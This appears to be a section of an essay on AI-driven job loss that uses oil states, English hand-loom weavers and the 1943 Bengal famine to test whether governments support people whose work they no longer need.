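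Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Infant mortality counts deaths before age one, and child mortality usually counts deaths before age five, but the two labels seem to be swapped. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, which reproduces World Bank data, lists 156.9 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, close to Eibl and Hertog's figures for children. Oman's under-five rate in 1971 was much higher, at 216.4, according to IndexMundi's *Oman*. For Equatorial Guinea, the figure of 109 matches the under-five rate. The comparison therefore sets deaths before age one in Oman against deaths before age five in Equatorial Guinea, which exaggerates the gap.

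The table below compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea on infant mortality and under-five mortality separately. The infant figures come from FRED's page on Oman and its *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea*, whose data start in 1982. The under-five figures come from UNICEF's *Oman* and *Equatorial Guinea*.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Before age one, 1982 | 71.5 | 129.1 |
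| Before age one, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Before age one, 2023 | 8.4 | 49.1 |
| Before age five, 1990 | 39.4 | 176.7 |
| Before age five, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| Before age five, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

From 1982 to 2010, infant mortality fell by 87 per cent in Oman and 42 per cent in Equatorial Guinea, partly because Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea earned little from oil until the mid-1990s. But Oman also did better over the same number of years with oil. Its infant mortality fell by about 90 per cent between 1967 and 1995, compared with 58 per cent in Equatorial Guinea between 1995 and 2023.

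Oil doesn't seem to have made life more dangerous for infants in Equatorial Guinea. Their death rate fell by 6 per cent in the decade before 1995 and by 22 per cent in the decade after it, although vaccines and foreign aid were also saving lives across Africa at the time. But the government did far less with the oil money than it could have. UNICEF estimates that 3,727 children under five died there in 2024. At Oman's death rate, about 560 would have died. Malaria, which is common in Equatorial Guinea and rare in Oman, accounts for some of the difference. Much of the rest fits the description of lethal neglect. Only 65 per cent of people in Equatorial Guinea have even basic drinking water, and 53 per cent of children get a second dose of measles vaccine. In Oman the figures are 93 and 99 per cent.

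Equatorial Guinea's rulers neglected their people even though the state could afford basic support. If a basic health service cost $200 per person a year, it would take 2.5 per cent of an oil income of $8,000 per person, or 5 per cent if only half of that income reached the government. Spending that little would hardly weaken a state against its rivals, so the rulers must have withheld support for reasons that had little to do with competition. It is therefore less reassuring that a rich enough state could easily afford to keep everyone alive.

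### How a revolt changed Oman's government

Political scientists have made opposite predictions about what rulers will do with oil money, and both have come true in Oman. According to rentier-state theory, which grew out of studies of the Middle East, rulers will spend it on schools, hospitals and jobs to buy their people's loyalty. Other scholars have built formal models in which rulers keep the money for themselves, because a healthier and better-educated population would add little to the rulers' income and might organise against them.

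Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, refused to share the first oil revenue. In 1968 his government budgeted 75 per cent of its spending for defence, 1.3 per cent for health and 0.8 per cent for education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people.

By then his government was fighting left-wing rebels, who had risen in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 and declared three years later that they wanted to free the whole country. Eibl and Hertog write that hunger and the promise of progress mattered more to ordinary fighters than Marxism did. By mid-1970 a second group was attacking the army in the Omani heartland. In July, Qaboos deposed his father with British backing.

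Within days, the new sultan ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Total public spending more than doubled in 1971 but stayed below revenue because oil income was growing so fast. Qaboos also spent heavily on the army, which still received 45 per cent of a far larger budget in 1975. British officials reported that the new services were winning Dhofaris back to the government, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels.

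Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil states neglect their people by default but may become generous when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Repression alone is risky because soldiers may change sides, and giving up part of the oil money is better for the ruler than losing all of it. Oil also lets a ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics, whereas a poor government often has to choose between them.

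They expect other threats to have less effect. A ruler can buy off palace rivals privately, and separatists are unlikely to accept a national health service in place of independence. Equatorial Guinea seems to fit this account. The plotters in the best-known attempt to overthrow Obiang, in 2004, relied on foreign mercenaries, and building clinics would not have stopped them.

### Evidence from other oil states

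Oman could be a special case because Britain had so much influence there, so Eibl and Hertog also tested their theory on countries around the world since 1950. They used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy database to identify mass movements that threatened a government. They then compared each oil-rich country that had such a movement with a weighted mix of oil-rich countries that didn't, choosing the weights so that the two had followed similar paths before the threat appeared. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a year from oil.

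Over the next 15 years, secondary-school enrolment in the threatened oil states was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison, and access to health care and basic education was more equal. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in countries with little oil or in those where the movement was separatist. A second statistical method gave broadly the same pattern.

These results support the theory, but there are reasons for caution. Revolts don't break out at random, so the threatened countries may have differed from the others in ways the method missed. The two measures of equality are expert ratings from the same database as the data on threats, which makes the enrolment figures more persuasive. The effect appeared only for left-wing movements, perhaps because they were the ones demanding redistribution. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil states without a threat do less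 for their people than states without oil. Their evidence that fear of revolt leads rulers to support their people is therefore better than their evidence that rulers who feel safe neglect them.

Physical repression also increased after the threats. People in these countries got better schools but no more say in how the country was run, so they were closer to relative disempowerment than to either freedom or destitution.

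A ruler who wants to prevent conflict by sharing oil wealth may have to spend a lot. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict more effectively than payments to local governments.

Drago and Laine don't think people could rely on this motive once AI does most work. They argue that a ruler could return to repression after the danger had passed, and that AI would help the state detect and defeat nearly any uprising. Oman's history counts against the first argument. The rebel movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government still provides generous public services half a century later. Eibl and Hertog suggest that such services last partly because removing them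 would give opponents a cause to organise around.

However, Omanis never completely lost the ability to frighten their government. When protests spread across the Arab world in early 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. If AI made protest harmless to a ruler, he could cut services without fearing the reaction. Oman therefore shows that government support can continue after a particular revolt ends, but not that it would continue if revolt were impossible.

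### Norway before and after oil

Norway already had a strong state when a company struck oil in the Ekofisk field in 1969. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. It also had a welfare state. The national insurance scheme, which pays old-age and disability pensions, began in 1967.

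Norwegian voters could therefore influence what happened to the oil money. The state took large stakes in the fields and now taxes oil profits at 78 per cent. Parliament created a fund in 1990 to invest the surplus abroad, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. Under current rules, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, estimated at 3 per cent a year. Drago and Laine valued the fund at more than $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, and it has since passed $2 trillion. Three per cent of $2 trillion is $60 billion a year, or more than $10,000 per person. The money goes into the government's budget, not directly to citizens.

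Norway shows that a democracy can take control of a huge windfall and share it widely, but it is a weak test of step 4. If oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, the government still needs the other 70 per cent, much of which comes from people's work and spending. Norwegian voters have never had to defend their pensions against a state that did not need their work. Norway could also charge a very high tax because nobody can move an oil field abroad, whereas AI companies can move some of their profits. Holden is cautious about how far other countries could copy Norway, especially poorer or less democratic ones.

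### The dispute over the resource curse

Studies of many countries have found mixed results. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also links oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

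Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the link between oil and authoritarian rule. Many earlier studies compared countries with oil to countries without it. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, for example, can't separate the effect of oil from the effects of their other differences, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew.

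Andersen and Ross reply in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period together hides a change in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took control of it in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross analyzed the years since about 1980 separately in Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely. This is a good reply because oil money can free a ruler from having to tax his people only if it reaches his government rather than a foreign company.

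In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries that had an oil boom with a weighted average of similar countries that had not. Oil reduced democracy in the long run in most of them, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Drago and Laine use this result to argue for strengthening democratic institutions before AI arrives. The result is encouraging for today's democracies, but only a few of the 12 countries can have been highly democratic beforehand, and their governments still needed workers.

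Living conditions in a new oil state can improve even as democracy weakens. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) studied countries that were not rich in resources until they made major discoveries after 1950. Income per person rose and stayed higher, education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions became weaker.

Most other studies find that resource wealth is bad for health and schooling. Eibl and Hertog explain that many of them adjust for GDP per person, which oil increases. Suppose oil makes a poor country rich and its infant mortality falls from 100 to 60 per 1,000. A country that became equally rich through manufacturing might have a rate of 20. Adjusting for income means comparing 60 with 20, which makes oil look harmful even though infant mortality fell by 40 per 1,000.

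Comparing an oil state with its own past shows whether its people became worse off, while comparing it with equally rich countries shows whether its government did as much for them as it could afford. Equatorial Guinea looks moderately successful on the first comparison and terrible on the second. Step 4 is about what governments do with the means they have, so the second comparison tests it more directly.

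### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

Some writing on AI greatly overstates poverty in oil states. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is almost certainly false for Oman, where, according to UNICEF, 99 per cent of people have at least basic sanitation, 99 per cent of young people can read and 98 per cent of primary-age children attend school. Saudi Arabia's infant mortality is even lower than Oman's. Reliable poverty rates for the two countries are hard to find, and some of their citizens are certainly poor, but these figures are incompatible with most people being destitute. Eibl, in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa*, writes that Gulf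 states with plenty of oil and few workers have all built generous welfare systems.

Venezuela suffered mass poverty after its economy collapsed in the 2010s. But its government had previously spent large amounts of oil money on social programmes, so the collapse is better evidence that a country can manage oil badly than that its ruler never needed to share the money.

Gulf governments have supported their citizens partly by employing them. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026). It finds that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing but may also leave people dangerously dependent on the state. Citizens who can expect a well-paid government job have little reason to accept a private employer's wage,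 so they may be in trouble if the government stops hiring.

Foreign workers do much of the remaining work. They made up about 42 per cent of Saudi Arabia's residents in the 2022 census and make up almost nine-tenths of Qatar's. They build towers, drive taxis and nurse the sick, but very few can become citizens. The Gulf's sponsorship system, which several states have relaxed in recent years, ties a worker's right to stay to an employer, so someone who loses a job usually has to leave.

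This arrangement doesn't fit a simple version of step 4. Gulf states do the most for citizens, whose work they could often manage without, and much less for the foreigners whose work they rely on. Foreign workers have little bargaining power despite being useful, because employers can easily recruit others from abroad. Citizens are harder to replace or deport, and they could threaten the government if it abandoned them. They are also few, so each can receive a large amount. Eibl and Hertog's account of fear explains much of this, though rulers may also feel real obligations to people of their own nation and religion.

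If machines took over the foreigners' jobs, Gulf citizens might hardly notice a difference in their benefits. The foreigners would go home to countries such as Nepal, where money sent by people working abroad equals about a quarter of GDP. Those countries would lose that income and would probably have few large AI companies to tax. Irwin and colleagues point out that most leading AI companies are in a handful of rich countries. Most of the world's population may therefore end up more like Qatar's foreign workers than its citizens.

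### Differences between oil and AI

Oil gives a government new income without taking away people's existing livelihoods. When Obiang's circle kept the oil money, most people in Equatorial Guinea could still farm, fish or trade much as before. Advanced AI would make the state richer while removing the wages most people live on. If a government kept the new income as Equatorial Guinea's did, its people would be worse off than before, even if it treated them no more harshly. Studies that find oil is good for health are therefore only limited grounds for optimism about AI.

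People in oil states can also leave. Up to a third of Equatorial Guinea's population fled under the dictator who ruled before Obiang, and many found work in neighbouring countries or Spain. Their chances would have been much worse if no country had needed workers. Rulers also depend on foreign economies, because they sell oil to countries where people earn and spend wages. Oman's rulers relied on British advisers and weapons, and British officials pressed them to build schools and hospitals. If every major economy ran on AI, perhaps no outside power would have an interest in another country's workers.

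Oil reserves run down and prices can collapse, so rulers have some reason to prepare their people for other work. Saudi Arabia launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to reduce its dependence on oil. Drago and Laine connect the plan with the country's reforms in the treatment of women, many more of whom now have jobs. A government living on income from AI would have less reason to prepare for that income running out. Even the richest oil rulers also have to keep their guards and officials loyal, but a government with AI might need fewer of them if AI could do their work too.

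Other differences make AI less worrying. It could produce far more per person than the $8,000 that Oman and Equatorial Guinea received from their resources, so keeping everyone alive would take a much smaller share of the total. Equatorial Guinea's rulers wouldn't give up a few per cent of their resource income, but some governments or wealthy owners might give up a hundredth of that share out of mild sympathy or to avoid trouble. If supporting people cost less, sympathy would be enough in more places, though people would have no way to insist on that support.

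Voters in many rich countries can also still remove their governments as AI arrives, which the people of Oman and Equatorial Guinea never could. In this respect the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is much closer to Norway than to either of them. But private investors own most American AI companies, whereas Norway's government controlled its oil from the beginning. American voters would have to win a large share of the income from companies that already have money and political influence. Norway wrote the law for its fund six years before it had any money to put in, while the state still depended on most voters' work and taxes.

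## Weavers in England and labourers in Bengal who lost their earnings

English hand-loom weavers and rural labourers in Bengal lost the earnings they lived on, as people would if AI took over their work, whereas most people in Equatorial Guinea kept their livelihoods when oil came. Between 1800 and 1850 the weavers became desperately poor, but they did not starve in large numbers. In Bengal, a famine that began in 1943 killed at least 1.5 million people, although the economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had almost as much rice as usual. Both cases test step 5, the claim that people who own nothing have no income once their wages go.

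### How the weavers lost their living

Machines at first made the weavers prosperous. From the 1770s, spinning machines produced far more cotton yarn than the country's weavers could use, so merchants competed for weavers. The work was easy to learn and needed only a cheap loom at home, so many people took it up. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned almost twice as much as they would have without the boom.

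Weavers' high pay also gave inventors a reason to replace them. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the thread across the cloth only about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand-weaver managed 65. But factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to tend it at lower wages. Another new machine, which prepared the yarn, soon let one woman and an assistant run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more than before the boom, a power loom would have had to run twice as fast to pay for itself, and no loom ran that fast until about 1820.

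| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | None | None |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | About 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Weavers' weekly earnings fell much earlier than their numbers did. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives an average of 20 shillings in 1806, 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820 (a shilling was 12 pence), and 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six had about 47 shillings a week left for food and clothes in 1814, after paying rent and repairing the looms. By 1833 it had less than 8 shillings.

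A parliamentary committee worked out what these wages would buy. Between 1797 and 1804, a weaver earning nearly 27 shillings a week could buy 100 pounds of flour or 826 pounds of potatoes. The average across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat was 281 pounds. It fell to 103 pounds by 1818–25. Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers*, the record of an 1835 Commons debate, gives 81 pounds for 1834, though the MP who quoted the figures mistook them for flour alone.

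For most of this time, nearly all the weavers still had work. Their number stayed at about 240,000 from 1820 to 1831, so anyone who only counted jobs would have seen little wrong.

### What historians dispute

Weavers' earnings had fallen 59 per cent by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse to the spread of power looms in the 1810s, but *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, argues that machinery can't have caused the early distress, and that weavers' wages fell so low that employers had little reason to buy power looms. MPs at the time blamed the flood of new weavers and the war with France, which had closed foreign markets. These seem better explanations of the early fall, while the power loom explains why earnings never recovered.

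Historians also disagree about why so many weavers stayed. David Landes and Eric Hobsbawm stress the weavers' dislike of factory discipline. A weaver at home worked beside his family and chose his own hours instead of following a factory bell. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but point out that there were few other jobs. In 1820 cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving. One MP told the Commons in 1835 that other trades pitied the weavers but wouldn't let them in, because newcomers would drag down everyone's wages.

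Historians have argued longest about whether other workers gained from the new machines. Allen estimates that average real wages rose by 25 per cent between 1815 and 1851, while Gregory Clark estimates 51 per cent. They largely agree about what people earned but differ about the prices of goods such as bread. On either estimate, weavers' real earnings fell sharply. A hand-loom weaver and a building labourer in Lancashire earned similar amounts around 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourer earned three or four times as much.

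### Parliament and the minimum wage

Weavers spent decades asking Parliament for a legal minimum wage. In 1808 a minister, George Rose, proposed a bill to set one. According to Hansard, he doubted it was wise but said both weavers and employers wanted it. A witness quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* said the smaller manufacturers in his town had generally petitioned for it. A minimum would have bound their rivals too, so this kind of rule could make step 2 of the argument false.

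Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the father of the future prime minister, replied that few employers supported the bill. He predicted that employers would dismiss workers and leave the parishes to support them. Rose withdrew his proposal the same day. The next year, Lancashire weavers petitioned again. Hansard records that one MP wanted to reject the petition immediately, as a kindness, so that the weavers would stop hoping. The House let it lie on the table and took no further action.

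The weavers had few other ways to apply pressure. Until 1824, it was a crime for workers to agree to demand higher wages, and the authorities jailed strikers after 10,000 weavers stopped work in 1813. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote. In August 1819, about 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

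In 1834 the MP John Maxwell asked for an inquiry into the distress of weavers, whose number he put at 500,000, according to Hansard. His figure is more than twice the usual estimate for cotton weavers, probably because it included people who wove silk, linen and wool. The committee that followed recommended letting local boards set minimum wages. The Commons voted 129 to 41 against considering a bill.

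Opponents of a minimum wage argued that a starving weaver would accept nine shillings whatever the legal minimum was, and that a higher wage would encourage manufacturers to buy power looms. Allen's calculations suggest they were right about the looms. A minimum wage would probably have helped some weavers but put others out of work.

But Parliament could also have paid the weavers directly. William Gillon, another MP, pointed out that it had just voted £20 million to compensate slave owners for the end of slavery in the colonies, and said he would gladly support the same for the weavers. That sum would have given each of the 188,000 cotton weavers of 1835 about £106, or more than six years' earnings. The government ignored the suggestion, so the weavers got no compensation for the lost value of their work, although Parliament had compensated slave owners for losing people they held as property.

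### Relief under the Poor Law

The weavers had one legal claim to support. Since 1601, English law had required each parish to relieve its own poor through a tax on local property. In bad years, Lancashire parishes gave weavers small sums on top of their earnings. At its peak around 1818, poor relief in England and Wales cost nearly £8 million a year, or about 2 per cent of national income. Lancashire spent less than half the national average per head, so weavers there received little.

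The people who paid the tax had some reason to accept it. In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), George Boyer argues that employers could dismiss workers in a slump, let all the local taxpayers keep them alive, and hire them again when trade improved. This arrangement worked only while employers expected to want the workers back, and by the 1830s few can have expected to want hand-loom weavers back.

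In 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. Senior's *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* had blamed payments to people in work for encouraging idleness and holding down wages. The new law grouped parishes into unions and aimed to support able-bodied people only inside workhouses, where conditions were to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. The economist Mark Blaug argued in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963) that the commissioners had confused cause and effect, and that parishes topped up wages because they were already too low to live on.

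One man who had been a weaver for forty years told the 1835 committee that he expected to end up under the new system. In practice, the system was less severe in the north than intended. Local people resisted it fiercely, and many northern unions went on paying small sums to people in their own homes. Todmorden, home of the mill owner and MP John Fielden, who campaigned for the weavers, had no workhouse until the 1870s.

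Charity gave the weavers some help. After a crash in 1825, weavers in east Lancashire rioted in April 1826 and smashed more than 1,000 power looms. Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* concludes that their way of life never fully recovered from this slump. A relief fund then offered £25,000 towards shipping weavers to North America if others would give £50,000. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017) reproduces the plan, which would have moved about 1,200 families at just over £60 per family. Even if it had succeeded, more than nine-tenths of the weavers would have stayed behind.

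### What became of the weavers and their children

The trade shrank mainly because children stopped entering it. Edward Baines, a newspaper owner and MP, advised weavers in 1835 to put their children into other work, and many did. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850, many of them women and children. Older weavers often kept working at home for whatever pay they could get. In December 1837, according to Hansard, they told Parliament that their distress was worse than in any earlier year.

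A royal commission also looked into their condition and reported in 1841. According to History of Information, the report's main author was Nassau Senior, who had helped write the Poor Law report. The 1841 report offered weavers little except advice to leave the trade. By 1860 only about 10,000 remained in it.

There was no famine, but some weavers may still have died of neglect, since nobody counted how many died early from poor food, cold or disease in crowded towns. Most families, though, got through on low pay, parish relief, charity and, above all, their children's wages. The children could earn those wages only because the factories that ruined their parents needed workers. If AI had taken the factory jobs as well, the whole burden of supporting these families would have fallen on parishes that were already reluctant to pay.

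Weavers in Bengal had no such protection. In the 1835 debate, John Bowring, an MP who opposed the minimum wage, said that English cloth had destroyed the trade of the weavers of Dacca, that many of them had died of hunger, and that most of the rest had become farm workers. He didn't mention that Bengal had no Poor Law, and he may have exaggerated, because he was using the weavers' fate to argue that no wage law could save a dying trade.

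### The Bengal famine of 1943

A century later, millions of people in Bengal lived by working on other people's land or by selling small services to those who did. They had almost no savings and bought much of their rice. In spring 1942 Japan conquered neighbouring Burma, which had exported rice to India. In October a cyclone and a crop disease damaged Bengal's main harvest. The government was also paying for much of its heavy war spending by creating money. Traders and better-off families bought rice because they expected its price to rise, which pushed the price up further. In Calcutta, it rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943, and it went much higher in some districts.

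Estimates of the number of deaths range from the official Famine Inquiry Commission's 1.5 million to as many as 3.8 million, from the historian Paul Greenough. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna suggest 2.1 million, and Sen put the number at about 3 million. Bengal had about 60 million people, so between 2.5 and 6 per cent of them died. The estimates differ because officials recorded deaths badly and because epidemics of malaria, cholera and smallpox kept killing weakened people well into 1944.

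The victims came mainly from a few occupations. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen found the highest rates of destitution among farm labourers, fishermen, transport workers and people who husked rice for a living. Farmers with their own land suffered much less, and so did sharecroppers, who were poor but received part of the harvest instead of a money wage.

### Sen's entitlement approach

Sen explained this pattern with the idea of entitlement, meaning the set of goods a person can legally obtain through work, property, trade or public support. A person begins with an endowment, which may be land, tools or just the ability to work. He can eat what he grows or exchange what he has for food. He starves if none of the combinations of goods that he could obtain includes enough to eat. For a labourer with nothing to sell but his work, the limit is simple:

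food he can buy = wage ÷ price of food

Suppose a labourer earns 30 rupees a month, and rice costs a quarter of a rupee per kilogram. He can buy 120 kilograms. His family of five needs 60, so half his pay is left for everything else. If the price of rice triples while he keeps his job at the same wage, he can buy only 40 kilograms, and the family goes hungry even if it spends nothing on fuel, clothes or rent.

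Other people in the same district fare differently, as these invented figures show.

| Person | Rice obtainable before | Rice obtainable after the price triples |
|---|---|---|
| Labourer paid in money | 120 kg | 40 kg |
| Barber who also loses half his customers | 120 kg | 20 kg |
| Factory worker allowed 60 kg at the old price | 120 kg | 80 kg |
| Sharecropper who keeps 120 kg of the harvest | 120 kg | 120 kg |

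The barber is worst off, because his neighbours give up haircuts to buy rice. This can happen even if the district has no less rice than before. The army, the city or a trader who expects a higher price may buy what the labourer and the barber can no longer afford.

The labourer in the example loses 67 per cent of the food he could buy. The weavers lost 71 per cent between about 1800 and 1834. They survived partly because they began with far more than they needed, and partly because the fall took more than thirty years. Bengal's labourers started close to the minimum they needed, and their fall took a few months.

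The weavers' wages fell, while in Bengal the price of basic necessities rose. Advanced AI could lower wages and bid up the price of land and energy at the same time.

### Whether Bengal ran out of rice

Sen estimated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. If he was right, the shortage was too small to explain millions of deaths, and the main cause must have been that many people could not afford rice. Before Sen, most people assumed that famines happened because there was too little food.

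Critics think Sen trusted poor harvest figures, which officials often estimated by eye. Peter Bowbrick argued in *The Causes of Famine* (1986) that Sen had seriously underestimated the shortage. In *Entitlement, Shortage and the 1943 Bengal Famine* (2003), Mark Tauger used records from rice research stations to argue that crop disease had destroyed much more of the harvest than the official statistics showed. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also believes that there was a real shortage, and that the British authorities failed to cover it because they put the war first.

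The critics have a strong case about the statistics. If the harvest was as bad as Tauger thinks, price controls or cash would not have been enough, and many of the victims could have survived only with grain from outside. But entitlement explains who died, whichever side is right about the harvest. A shortage doesn't explain why fishermen starved while sharecroppers usually survived.

This matters for AI because the predicted hunger would occur in a rich economy. Bengal was poor, and if it ran short of rice, its famine is weak evidence that people can starve when there is enough food. Sen's study of Bangladesh in 1974 is better evidence. Floods that year put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice rose steeply. Many thousands of people died, though more food was available per head than in any other year between 1971 and 1975.

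### Whom the wartime government fed

The government did protect some people from high prices. With Japanese forces on the border, it wanted to keep Calcutta's factories, docks and railways running. From August 1942, the Bengal Chamber of Commerce, which mainly represented British-owned firms, ran a scheme that supplied cheap grain to workers in important industries. Officials called such people "priority classes".

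In effect, the army got food first, then workers in war industries, transport and government offices, then the rest of Calcutta. People in the countryside came last, although they had grown the rice. Government agents bought grain in rural districts to feed the city, which pushed up rural prices even more. Very few of Calcutta's own residents starved. Most of those who died on its streets had walked in from the villages. In October 1943 the government passed an ordinance that allowed it to round up villagers who had come to the city and send them away.

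This is close to what step 4 predicts. The government fed people according to how much it needed them, and it needed a railwayman more than a landless labourer whom a farmer could easily replace. In Bengal, war made the government look after the people it needed for the war, partly with food it took from everyone else. This differs from the history of mass armies, which suggested that war makes governments look after their people.

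### Why the weavers received relief

Hardly any of the weavers could vote, so voting did not save them. Even after the reform of 1832, fewer than one in five men in England and Wales could vote. In 1943 Bengal had an elected assembly and Indian ministers, but a British governor could overrule them, and only about one person in seven could vote. The government had also jailed the leaders of the main opposition party, the Indian National Congress.

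Fear of unrest helped people in both places, but only where they could cause trouble. Lancashire's weavers lived close together in an industrial district, and the government remembered the French Revolution. It sent soldiers against rioters, but riots also drew attention, and charity usually followed. In Bengal, Calcutta's industrial workers were best placed to threaten the government because they could have stopped the supply of weapons by striking, and they got cheap rice. Villagers were much less of a threat because they were scattered over thousands of square miles and were soon too weak to walk far.

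The law probably made the biggest difference. An English parish had a duty to relieve its poor, and a tax to pay for it, whether or not anyone in London decided there was an emergency. India's Famine Codes told officials to provide public works and food once they declared a famine, so a government could avoid this duty by not declaring one. The government of Bengal never declared a famine in 1943. Its governor admitted in October that there was not enough food to give people the rations the code prescribed.

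However, local taxation can fund relief only when enough people in the area can pay. Ireland got its own Poor Law in 1838, and in 1847, during the potato famine, the British government made Irish property owners responsible for most of the cost of relief. In the worst-hit districts, so many people were destitute that the tax could not raise enough, and about a million people in Ireland died. A town whose residents had all lost their wages to AI would be in a similar position if the owners of the AI lived somewhere else.

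The Irish case also suggests how much distance from the government mattered. Ireland elected members to the same Parliament that had refused the weavers a minimum wage, but most British MPs didn't consider the Irish poor their responsibility. Bengal's labourers were even further from the government. The ministers who controlled the ships that could have brought them grain answered to voters in Britain, who needed the same ships for their own food.

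### Famine and democracy

Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that rulers never go hungry themselves, so they need some other reason to prevent famine, and that elections, opposition parties and a free press give them one. In August 1943, the Calcutta newspaper *The Statesman* published photographs of people dying in the Bengal famine, which made it much harder for officials in Delhi and London to play the famine down.

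Preventing famine is also cheap. Sen notes that a famine seldom affects more than 5 to 10 per cent of a country's people, and that these are the poorest, so replacing their lost income might cost about 3 per cent of national income. During a severe drought in 1973, the Indian state of Maharashtra gave public work to nearly 5 million people and avoided a famine. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since it became independent in 1947.

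Critics have offered several counter-examples:

- Bihar, in India, suffered a severe drought in 1966 and 1967. Officials counted just over 2,000 deaths from starvation, and researchers disagree about how many more there were.
- Bangladesh had an elected government when famine struck in 1974. The official count was 26,000 deaths, but some estimates exceed a million.
- Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had elected presidents when food crises killed people, though far fewer than in Bangladesh. Malawi's government had sold its grain reserve not long before.

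Defenders of Sen's claim reply that the smaller crises were not famines, and that Bangladesh, which became a one-party state in 1975, was not a functioning democracy. These replies protect the claim partly by narrowing what counts as a famine or a democracy. It seems safe to make the weaker claim that secure democracies very rarely let hundreds of thousands of people starve in a short time.

Even the weaker version has a limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen compared deaths in democratic India with the number there would have been at China's normal death rate. They pointed out that the extra deaths, from ordinary hunger and disease, had exceeded the toll of China's 1958 to 1961 famine every eight years. Children who die a few at a time from poor food and dirty water usually don't make headlines or embarrass ministers as a famine does. If people lost their incomes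 to AI gradually, they might die the way India's chronically hungry did, rather than in a sudden disaster like the Bengal famine.

Unlike the victims of past famines, workers displaced by AI could be a majority of voters, so they wouldn't have to rely on the sympathy of people who have enough to eat. Replacing all their pay would cost far more than 3 per cent of today's national income, though providing only bare subsistence would cost much less.

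### Deaths without a decision to kill

Some governments have starved people on purpose, but the evidence that Britain did so in Bengal is weak. Officials instead made a series of decisions with other aims. In 1942 they removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed tens of thousands of boats, so that an invading Japanese army could not use them. This left fishermen without a living and made it harder to move food. Other Indian provinces stopped exporting grain in order to protect their own people. In August 1943 the British war cabinet agreed to ship only a fraction of the 500,000 tons of grain that India's government wanted, because it prioritized military operations and Britain's food stocks.

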